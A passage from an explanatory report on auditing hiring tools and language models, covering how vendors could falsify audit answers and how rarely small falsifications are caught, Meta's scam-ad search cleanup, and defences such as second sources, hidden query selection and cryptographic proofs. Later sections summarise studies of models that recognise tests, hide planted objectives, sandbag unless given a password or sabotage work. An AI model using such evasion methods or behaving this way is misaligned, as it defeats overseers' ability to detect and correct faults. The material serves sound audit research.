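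The historical records that O'Neil prefers have the same weakness if the company supplies them and nobody else can confirm them. Job applicants can usually confirm a hiring tool's records, because they know whether they got an interview. NIST avoids the problem in its face recognition tests by running each vendor's software itself.

A company could also answer honestly during the audit and change its system afterwards. The new system would have to give the same answers to the old queries, in case the auditor repeats them, but it could behave differently on everything else. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing queries protects against this better than choosing them at random. In their experiments on common models for tabular data, more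 flexible models were harder to audit robustly. An auditor therefore can't rely on well-chosen queries to make up for having no second source.

### How few answers a company has to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* gives the smallest number of answers a company must falsify to pass a test of the demographic parity gap:

changes needed ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

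The result is rounded up to a whole number. Changing one answer moves one group's selection rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so a change has more effect in the smaller group.

In the hiring audit of 200 men and 200 women, the gap was 0.12. With a tolerance of 0.05, the vendor has to hide an excess of 0.07, which takes 0.07 × 200 = 14 false answers out of 400. Hiding an excess of 0.01 would take only two. Two false answers would also get this tool past the four-fifths rule.

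An auditor can try to catch the vendor by including check queries, for which the auditor already knows how the real system answers. If the vendor falsifies m of n answers and can't recognise the checks, each check has a chance of 1 − m/n of escaping. With k checks, the chance that at least one exposes a false answer is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

If the vendor falsifies two of 400 answers and the auditor checks 20, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. To hide an excess of 0.1, the vendor must falsify 20 answers, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

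| Excess gap to hide | False answers in 400 | Chance that 20 checks expose it | Chance that 50 checks expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.07 | 14 | 51% | 83% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 64% | 92% |

Small lies are very hard to catch. If a company falsified two of its 400 answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the queries to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. An auditor who knew that many would have little need for the audit interface. But a company gains little by hiding an excess of 0.01 when chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by 0.05. Such a small lie matters mainly when the law sets a fixed cut-off and the system falls just short of it.

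Adding queries to an audit doesn't improve the chance of catching a false answer unless the auditor also checks more answers. In a balanced audit of 4,000 queries, a company must falsify 20 answers to hide an excess of 0.01. That is still only one answer in 200, so 20 checks have about a 10% chance of finding a false one.

Falsified answers are harder to detect when the groups differ in size. With 360 men and 40 women, a vendor can hide an excess of 0.1 by falsifying four answers about women, and 20 checks spread at random would expose this only about 18% of the time. If the auditor instead makes ten checks for each sex, the chance of exposure returns to about 64%, because the vendor must falsify a tenth of the answers about women or a tenth of those about men.

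These figures all assume that the vendor can't spot the checks. If it recognises half of them and answers those honestly, the chance of exposing an excess of 0.1 falls from 64% to about 40%.

The source of the known answers also matters. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* suggests getting them from the company's public interface or paying people to label the queries. But human labels give the correct answer, which isn't always the one the real system would give. If the tool rejects an applicant whom human judges thought suitable, that may be a mistake by the tool and not a falsified answer. An auditor who wants to accuse a company of lying needs known answers obtained through the product its customers use.

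### Documented cases

The clearest account of a company adapting to a regulator's queries concerns advertising, not an AI model. Meta runs the Ad Library, a searchable public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents described by Reuters (2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were using the Ad Library as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scam advertisements, and feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

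Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In one week near the end of the effort, staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements, and none in the last four days. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta added the tactic to a "playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

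Meta replied that this wasn't misleading, because it had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point. Users in Japan stopped seeing those advertisements too, so the case isn't fairwashing in the strict sense. But the regulators' searches no longer gave a representative picture, because Meta had cleaned up most thoroughly where it expected them to look. A vendor could do the same by fixing its hiring tool only for the nursing applications it expects an auditor to send. The auditor would then draw the wrong conclusion about how the tool treats engineers' applications, even though every answer it gave was true.

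Check queries wouldn't have exposed this, since the library matched the platforms. A better test would have used searches that Meta couldn't predict, or advertisements collected from ordinary users' screens. New York University researchers were collecting political advertisements this way when Facebook disabled their accounts in 2021.

In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission later concluded that millions of scam advertisements had produced billions of views in the European Union. Its preliminary finding against Meta concerns how the company assessed and reduced the risk of scams, not the searches, and Meta can still contest it.

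TikTok's research interface shows how hard it is to tell deception from error. Approved researchers use it to request data about videos. *TikTok's Research API (2025)* describes an earlier audit in which researchers found that the interface returned inaccurate data about some videos and no data about others that were still public. The faults probably affected many research projects, including work on the 2024 European elections, before TikTok appeared to fix them in September 2024. Researchers could detect the missing videos because they could also look at the public site.

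Missing data alone would have been weak evidence, because users delete videos or make them private. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API (2024)* reports that the interface returned at most 65% of about 72,000 requested videos, which is in line with other social networks. Neither paper shows that TikTok falsified anything on purpose.

Scientists found inconsistencies in data that Meta had given them through a sharing programme (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025). Critics of a later collaboration with academics, on whether Facebook's recommendations polarise people, pointed out that the algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it. Whatever the cause, the study may not describe what users normally saw.

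None of these cases shows a company giving an auditor false answers from a decision tool or a language model. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful fairwashing would go undetected.

### Comparing two sources

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* (Garcia Bourrée et al.) proposes that an auditor compare the audit interface with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the website where ordinary applicants submit their CVs. If both sources use the same data and always give the same answer to the same input, one unexplained difference is enough reason to suspect that the company falsified its answers.

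The sources seldom match so neatly. The audit interface might have a field for sex, while the website accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess the applicant's sex from the first name. A simple rule based on the last letters of French names is right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, the auditor should expect about seven mismatches even from an honest company. If the auditor treated more than 12 mismatches as evidence of manipulation, it would wrongly accuse an honest company about 3% of the time.

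The researchers tested the idea on census data, with a program that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The program's impact ratio for women was 0.24, far below the 0.80 limit. They simulated a dishonest audit interface that turned some of the women's negative results into positive ones. When it did so at a rate of 32%, the program appeared to pass. An auditor with 750 queries, 127 of them used for cross-checks, detected the deception 70% of the time. With about 340 cross-checks, the auditor always detected it but had fewer queries left to measure fairness.

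I would not plan an audit around those exact numbers.

With the same figures, the paper's formula for detection gives nearly 100% instead of 70%, and its formula for the smallest lie that would pass, as printed, gives a negative number. The argument for a second source doesn't depend on either formula, but an auditor should run a trial before deciding how many cross-checks to make.

The method also works only if the company does not recognise the auditor on the website, so auditors may have to disguise where their queries come from. The auditor must also work out the expected rate of mismatches without the company's help. If the company could persuade the auditor that 30% of comparisons normally disagree, it could hide many false answers within that allowance.

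When both conditions are met, a large excess of mismatches is good evidence that the two sources differ. It doesn't prove intent, as the TikTok case shows. If the sources match, the auditor is probably measuring the real system, but that system may still be unfair.

If a bank runs the software internally, an auditor could check the bank's records by asking a sample of applicants whether they got an interview. This costs more than querying a website, and rejected applicants may not reply.

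### Knowing some of the right answers

An auditor without a second source may still know how a competent system should answer. The 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studies an auditor with a private set of correctly labeled examples. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, so the auditor can suspect manipulation if the error rate is higher than expected of a good model.

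The auditor has to keep the labels private, because a company that knows them, and knows how many errors the auditor will tolerate, can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. This method therefore doesn't protect an auditor who uses a well-known public dataset.

A company can falsify some answers even when the auditor keeps the labels private. Suppose models for some task have true error rates between 10% and 20%, so the auditor accepts any error rate up to 20%. A company whose model errs on 10% of cases could then falsify another 40 answers in a balanced audit of 400 without exceeding the limit, which is enough to hide a gap of 0.20.

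The researchers found much the same in simulations that used census records and photographs of celebrities. They falsified the answers by applying standard methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. The simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then gave the auditor up to 5,000 labelled examples. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the amount of unfairness a company could hide fell towards zero, because good models all do well on that task and the auditor could set a strict limit. In the other three cases, a company could still hide some unfairness however many examples the auditor had.

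The method fails completely if the correct labels show no gap between the groups. Suppose equal shares of men and women are suitable for a job, but the tool rejects many suitable women. A vendor that falsely reports those women as selected makes its tool look both fairer and more accurate, so the auditor sees nothing suspicious. This weakness is awkward for hiring audits, which already lack correct labels for most rejected applicants.

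For language models, the method works best on questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic. It helps much less with advice or political bias, where competent models can reasonably differ.

### Hiding the audit among other questions

Another defence is to stop the company from knowing which answers the auditor will use. The protocol in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* has three steps:

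1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate queries, and the company answers all of them.
2. The company commits to its answers with a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The auditor then retrieves a random selection.
3. The auditor calculates the gap from that selection.

The retrieval uses private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an item from a database without the database's owner learning which item. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the company's server combines it with the whole database, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. Retrieval is fast, taking about a millisecond from a small database and less than four seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. The main burden is that the company has to answer the whole candidate set.

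Suppose the hiring vendor must answer 2,000 queries, half about men and half about women, and the auditor secretly selects 200 of each. To reduce the gap from 0.12 to the tolerance of 0.05 across all 2,000, the vendor must falsify 70 answers instead of 14. But 70 in 2,000 is the same proportion as 14 in 400, so 20 checks still have only a 51% chance of finding a false answer.

The benefit comes from the vendor's uncertainty about what gap the auditor's sample will show. If the vendor reduces the gap to exactly 0.05, the sample will show a larger one about half the time, and the vendor will fail. To be safer, it has to falsify more answers. Removing the whole gap takes 120 false answers, which raises the chance that 20 checks expose the falsification to 71%. Even then, the vendor would fail about a quarter of the time by chance. An honest vendor with no gap would fail just as often, so the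 auditor should use a larger sample or a looser tolerance.

The paper reports that hiding the queries often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance rose from 68% to 90% in the best case, with 50 checks on a program that predicts reoffending. In the worst case, on hate speech data in which the smaller group made up 8%, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The doubling is largely due to how the researchers set up the test. They set the tolerance at half the true gap, but the numbers of false answers they report are for a company that removes the whole gap, which takes about twice as much falsification. A company that accepted an even chance of passing would be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit. The paper's theorem also gives a number of false answers sufficient to pass with high probability, not the minimum needed.

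Hidden selection makes lying riskier, but it doesn't show that the committed answers match what real users get. The company knows the whole candidate set and can falsify answers throughout it, so the auditor still needs checks from another source. The candidate set also has to resemble the applications the bank receives.

Sharing candidate queries is a bigger drawback for language models. A developer that sees a large set of questions about dangerous abilities could train its next model to refuse those specific questions. A stronger protocol would let the auditor run encrypted queries through the model without the company seeing them. This takes far more computation and often requires changing the model.

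### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. A vendor could use one to prove that a particular answer came from a model it had committed to earlier, while keeping the weights secret. Researchers have also developed proofs that a decision tree was trained fairly, and certificates of fairness that cover the data a system receives in use.

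Such a proof is much stronger than a statistical check, because a vendor can't feasibly prove a false statement if the method is sound. But it covers only the statement proved. A vendor that proves its committed model gave the auditor's answers could still use a different model for the bank's applicants. To rule that out, the bank would need a proof with each decision, or a certificate covering the decisions it receives.

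The vendor has to cooperate, and producing the proofs can take a lot of computing. That may be acceptable for a small hiring model that makes a few thousand decisions a year, but a developer seems much less likely to prove every answer of a very large language model.

Secure hardware offers a similar assurance. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer where the computer's owner cannot alter a running program unnoticed. It can produce a signed statement identifying the program it ran. An auditor could use that statement to confirm that the model under test was the approved version, and a customer could later ask for the same statement.

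The auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the security of the device, and the company has to run its system on suitable machines. The signed statement covers only what ran inside the protected part. If a separate filter changes the answers afterwards, the auditor has to make sure the filter is covered too.

### When a different model answers

People who use a language model through a company's servers choose it by name and can't see which weights produce the answers. The company could substitute a smaller model to save money, or a compressed copy that behaves slightly differently. An audit of the original would then describe a model that customers no longer use, even if nobody meant to deceive the auditor.

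*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. It found that 11 of 31 services gave a different distribution of answers from those weights. Compression or a software fault could explain such a difference, so it isn't proof of fraud, but an auditor can't assume that two services with the same model name are running the same thing.

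The comparison has to be statistical because a language model's answers to the same question often vary. If a model refuses a borderline question 90% of the time, two attempts will disagree 18% of the time, so one mismatch means little. But if it refused 90 times out of 100 during the audit and 70 out of 100 a month later, the difference is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

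If a model's weights are secret, the auditor has no independent copy to compare with. The auditor can still detect a later change by repeating the audit's questions under the same settings and comparing the new answers with the saved ones. But this can't show that the company gave the auditor the same model it gives ordinary users. To check that, the auditor needs a second source of answers, from accounts the company doesn't connect with the audit.

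A language model can also mislead an auditor without its developer's help, by recognising a test and answering differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83. Proofs and secure hardware don't address this, because the right model is answering. Private retrieval doesn't either, because the model reads every candidate question before the auditor selects any. Auditors can make their questions more like real use, compare the answers with records of real conversations or, if they have white-box access, check the model's activations for signs that it recognises the test.

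## How well do audit methods find known faults?

The most direct way to validate an audit method is to apply it to systems whose faults the tester already knows. The tester counts how many of those faults the method finds and how often it reports a fault in a system that has none.

Readers can't tell how much a clean verdict lowers the chance of a fault unless they know the method's detection rate. Suppose 100 models in 1,000 have a hidden fault, and a method finds 35% of these faults with no false alarms. It clears 965 models, of which 65 are faulty, so a clean verdict lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 7%. A method that found 90% of the faults would lower it to about 1%.

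### What queries, access and computing power each add

Goyal and colleagues tested three audit tasks with known answers. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the model's internals, its data (the number of queries or transcripts) and its compute (the size of the probe), and ran every combination 64 times.

In the first task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap of 1,650 small classifiers, using between 4 and 100 queries each. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor who wants a better estimate mainly needs more outputs. The result strongly supports O'Neil's position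 for hiring software, provided the vendor's answers are honest.

In the second task, the researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers and simulated a developer who answered some queries dishonestly, giving the classifier's response to a different input. For each altered answer, the developer picked a similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. A probe given only the yes-or-no decisions had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the score behind each decision raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the classifier's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, raised it by another 0.06 for the last layer, almost nothing for the middle one and 0.05 for the first.

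This supports Casper and colleagues' case for access, though less than it first seems. The average gains bring the AUROC to about 0.69, so a typical probe with full access still made many mistakes. The simulated developer also handed over the classifier's true internal values for the substituted input. A dishonest developer could try to invent those values too, although Goyal and colleagues point out that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer. The probe also had no second source of answers to check against.

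The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used existing transcripts in which the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model got the same statement right when not instructed to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

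The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and none of the model's hidden layers. Adding one hidden layer raised this to 0.98, and probes with one hidden layer but only 100 transcripts reached 0.92. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the information needed for this task while revealing little of the model.

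The benefit of full access also varied between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Gemma would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral needs.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying knowledge of something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new ones. On one new kind, it was close to 0.50 for two of the models. More transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting the new kinds, and more access also made them worse on some kinds. The probes had probably learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive rather than lying in general.

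Because of this drop, a certifier who tested an auditor's lie detector only on familiar lies would approve it even though it does little better than guessing on others. Even the high scores are somewhat inflated, because the main charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data. An auditor with one attempt should expect slightly lower scores.

### Searching for a fault without knowing what it is

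The probes were designed with knowledge of what to look for, which auditors of general-purpose models often lack. To test the harder task of finding an unspecified fault, researchers deliberately train a fault into a language model and ask other people or AI agents to identify it. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a secret objective, to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training, and asked four teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The team that failed could only query the model, while one of the successful teams, described by Goyal and colleagues, had the model's weights and training data. The exercise is often cited in favour of deeper access, and it does suggest that deeper access helps.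 But it included only one black-box team, and it can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data.

AI agents can play such a game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and read the model's internals found the secret objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one. Searching the training data and reading the model's internals were both key to winning, so auditors with that access again have an advantage.

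Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and its tests correctly separated models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs. The other held hundreds of conversations without being told what to look for and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous faults, deliberately poor research and code written only to pass its tests.

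Audits may miss a fault even when the auditor has a hint about it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that fixed sets of black-box tests never exposed a model's secret loyalty until the auditor knew whom it favoured. Even then, the tests exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts, with no false alarms on untrained models.

### Which tools help an AI investigator?

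*AuditBench* provides the broadest comparison of tools. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and was trained further not to disclose it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
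|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Many prompts that make the model continue plain text | Black-box, with control of the format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make it write the user's messages | Black-box, with control of the format | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the start of its reply | Black-box, with control of the format | 51.6% |
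| Changing its activations to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three tools that sent many specially formatted prompts did best overall, and every white-box tool scored below 51.6%. None of the white-box tools helped to find one planted behaviour, which was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

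The evidence here supports O'Neil's position, provided the auditor can remove the chat format and write the start of the model's reply. An ordinary chatbot account may not allow this, but the developer can allow both without revealing any weights.

White-box tools may also have done badly because the agent used them badly. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. A tool for reading its activations gave the agent a good clue, features related to competitive programming, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. When a model was altered to be more "honest", it often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A skilled person, or a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, might get more from the same tools.

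The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% across tools on the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The average fell to 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had stricter training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

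*AuditBench* provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has a planted fault and the scoring did not penalize the agent for making nine wrong guesses along with a right one. A developer would soon stop trusting an auditor who reported ten faults if nine of them were false.

### When some of the suspects are innocent

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game that penalised false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

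The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, reword prompts and use probes on the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

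The failure was partly due to black-box methods. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms about the honest models' odd habits, and the team found the probes' results hard to trust.

Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This favours letting auditors fine-tune a model when they want to know what it can do, but fine-tuning is less helpful for determining whether the model was hiding something. With one auditing team and so few models, the game also can't give a reliable detection rate.

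In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied when access to a model's internals should help an auditor. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on up to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

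When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, white-box tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the decision improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Casper and colleagues are therefore right that an auditor needs something better than the model's explanations when those are misleading. But the gain was small even though the rules were simple, and it depended on choosing the right tool.

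### Positive controls

A chemist who finds no lead in a water sample can check the result by adding a known amount of lead, called a positive control, to a portion of the sample and measuring again. If the instrument still finds no lead, the first result doesn't show that the water was free of it. The equivalent rule for an AI audit is to report that it found no fault only if the same method finds a fault planted in the same system.

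In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to a technical fault. A language model should predict each token (a word or part of a word) only from the tokens before it. If a programming error lets later tokens influence earlier predictions, the model looks better in testing than it will be in use. To detect this error, the researchers run the model on two texts that differ only in the last token and check whether its internal values are identical at every earlier position, as they should be.

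The results would also be identical if the model had failed to load properly and wasn't responding to its input. So the researchers plant 24 faults in each model, of eight kinds at three depths. They report the model as clean only if the check finds all 24, and otherwise as "not audited". Across eight public models, the check traced all 192 planted faults to the right layer. Inspecting the settings meant to block later words, which is the usual practice, found none of them.

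In a comparison on 96 of these faults, a check that used only the model's output scores detected all 96 but couldn't locate any of them. This result is relevant to the argument over access, and it fits O'Neil's division of labour between auditors and repairers.

The researchers also found the fault in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, where nobody had planted it. They compared six pieces of published code with a reference version and found that two differed. Tests then confirmed that both let information from later words leak into earlier positions. Outside-the-box access, in this case to the code, therefore contributed to the finding. The leaks began only at the 256th token in one model and the 128th in the other, while the tests with planted faults had normally used texts of 48 tokens. An auditor who used only short texts could have found every planted fault and missed the faults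 in the released models. A positive control therefore shows only that a method can find faults like the planted ones under the conditions of the test.

An auditor of hiring software can run a simple test with a known fault without the vendor's help. Suppose the tool treats men and women equally. The auditor copies the results, changes some of the women's acceptances to rejections until the gap in acceptance rates is 0.10, and repeats the analysis. With 200 applications from each group, the standard error is about 0.05, so the 95% interval will exclude zero only about half the time. A report of "no significant gap" from a sample of that size therefore doesn't rule out a gap of 0.10. This test checks only the sample size and the arithmetic, not the choice of applications.

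A similar control for a whole audit of a language model takes much more work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic. Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated tester generated about 2,100 conversations with the models, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. A researcher who normally judges such audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

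The automated tester alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, including plain statements of their intent, but this evidence was lost when the tester summarised and averaged thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. A developer who relied only on the automated report would have cleared both models.

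Three successes out of three is encouraging but weak evidence. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model would be much harder to catch if it recognised the audit, or if it made its work slightly worse in ways that looked like honest mistakes.

The experiment also gives some support to critics of vendor control. The researchers trained the saboteurs on records of Anthropic's own internal use of Claude, which no outsider could have obtained without the company's agreement. An outside evaluator who wants a positive control for an unreleased model has to ask its developer to build the faulty copies or provide the means to build them. Embedded evaluators could reasonably make this help a condition of their work.

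### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults are a good substitute for natural ones when an auditor measures a gap in a hiring tool's decisions. If the tool selects women 10 percentage points less often than men, an auditor who counts its decisions will find the same gap whether a researcher trained the tool to produce it or the tool learned it from a bank's biased hiring decisions in the past.

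Using planted faults in place of natural ones is much riskier for language models. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusual traces in its activations. Natural faults may develop gradually, while the model is being trained on many subjects at once.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this matters. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the versions of a model usually showed it about equally often. They then tried four white-box tools on the models.

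Success varied widely with the method of planting, although the models behaved much alike. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a more realistic stage of the model's original training, and generally much harder still when a fresh model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The best planting method for one tool or quirk was often not the best for another. If an auditor reports that a white-box tool finds 80% of planted faults, that figure may therefore mostly reflect the planting method.

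This weakens the case for white-box tools, since planted faults provide much of the evidence for them. It doesn't show that testing outputs works better. An AI investigator that read samples of the models' ordinary answers usually failed to identify the quirk.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose that a realistic faulty model should keep its general abilities, and that its written reasoning and activations should resemble the original's. In 80 of the *Pando* models they checked, chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original's, and the score for natural reasoning to 47%. Retraining these models by another method repaired much of the damage. The models whose abilities improved most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words. The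 damage to its models may partly explain why *Pando* found no reliable benefit from that tool.

One study found that more realistic training often made a fault harder to detect, while the other found that healthier models could be easier to read. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of realism, but they make it hard to tell whether published detection rates are too high or too low.

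Wang and colleagues' own experiment has the same difficulty. They planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. The agent found racial bias most easily and age bias least. A white-box tool revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less of the bias about women in models with better chat quality. The best predictor of a black-box audit's success was how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box audits may therefore work less well on real models whose reasoning leaves out their biases.

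Audit methods do find some natural faults. Besides the two leaking models, Anthropic's red-teaming agent found unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that its conversations could drift into. But these cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural faults the same methods missed.

Developers could help by keeping old versions of models whose faults were discovered only after release. An auditor could then try a new method on an old version without knowing its fault. The auditor would have to be a person who hadn't heard about the fault, or an AI agent whose training data ended before it became public.

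## Would a second auditor get the same result?

Even when a method finds planted faults, two honest auditors who use it may disagree. Suppose a second auditor repeats the 400-application audit of the hiring tool with new CVs. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 0.07 (√2 × 0.05). One auditor could report a gap of 0.12 and the other 0.05 even if neither made a mistake. If the tool's true impact ratio is very close to the 0.80 limit, they will reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

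The choice of questions has the same effect on audits of language models. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) scored three small open models on three random subsets of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each subset had about 236 questions, 80% of those available. Scores typically varied by 1.5 percentage points between subsets, and by 3.8 at most. Two auditors would probably differ by more, because these subsets shared most of their questions. If each auditor drew 236 questions independently and the model got about half right, the difference would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. A second auditor can remove this error by reusing the first auditor's questions.

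### The same question asked twice

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it normally picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but some variation remains. Servers process many requests together, and the resulting small rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

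The variation matters most for agents, since one different word early on can lead to a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 software tasks ten times in each of 12 set-ups. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero.

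Total scores often vary much less between runs than individual results do. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent's total score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs, yet 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, found that almost 90% of benchmark results varied by less than a point between runs. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions. Two auditors who each report an average over a thousand questions should therefore agree closely, but they may well disagree about whether a model gives a particular dangerous answer.

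*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when success required four right answers to each of the four prompts in a family, 16 in all.

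For one prompt with c right answers out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model with five right answers scores 83% on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33%, on four. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family score, so small error rates add up quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

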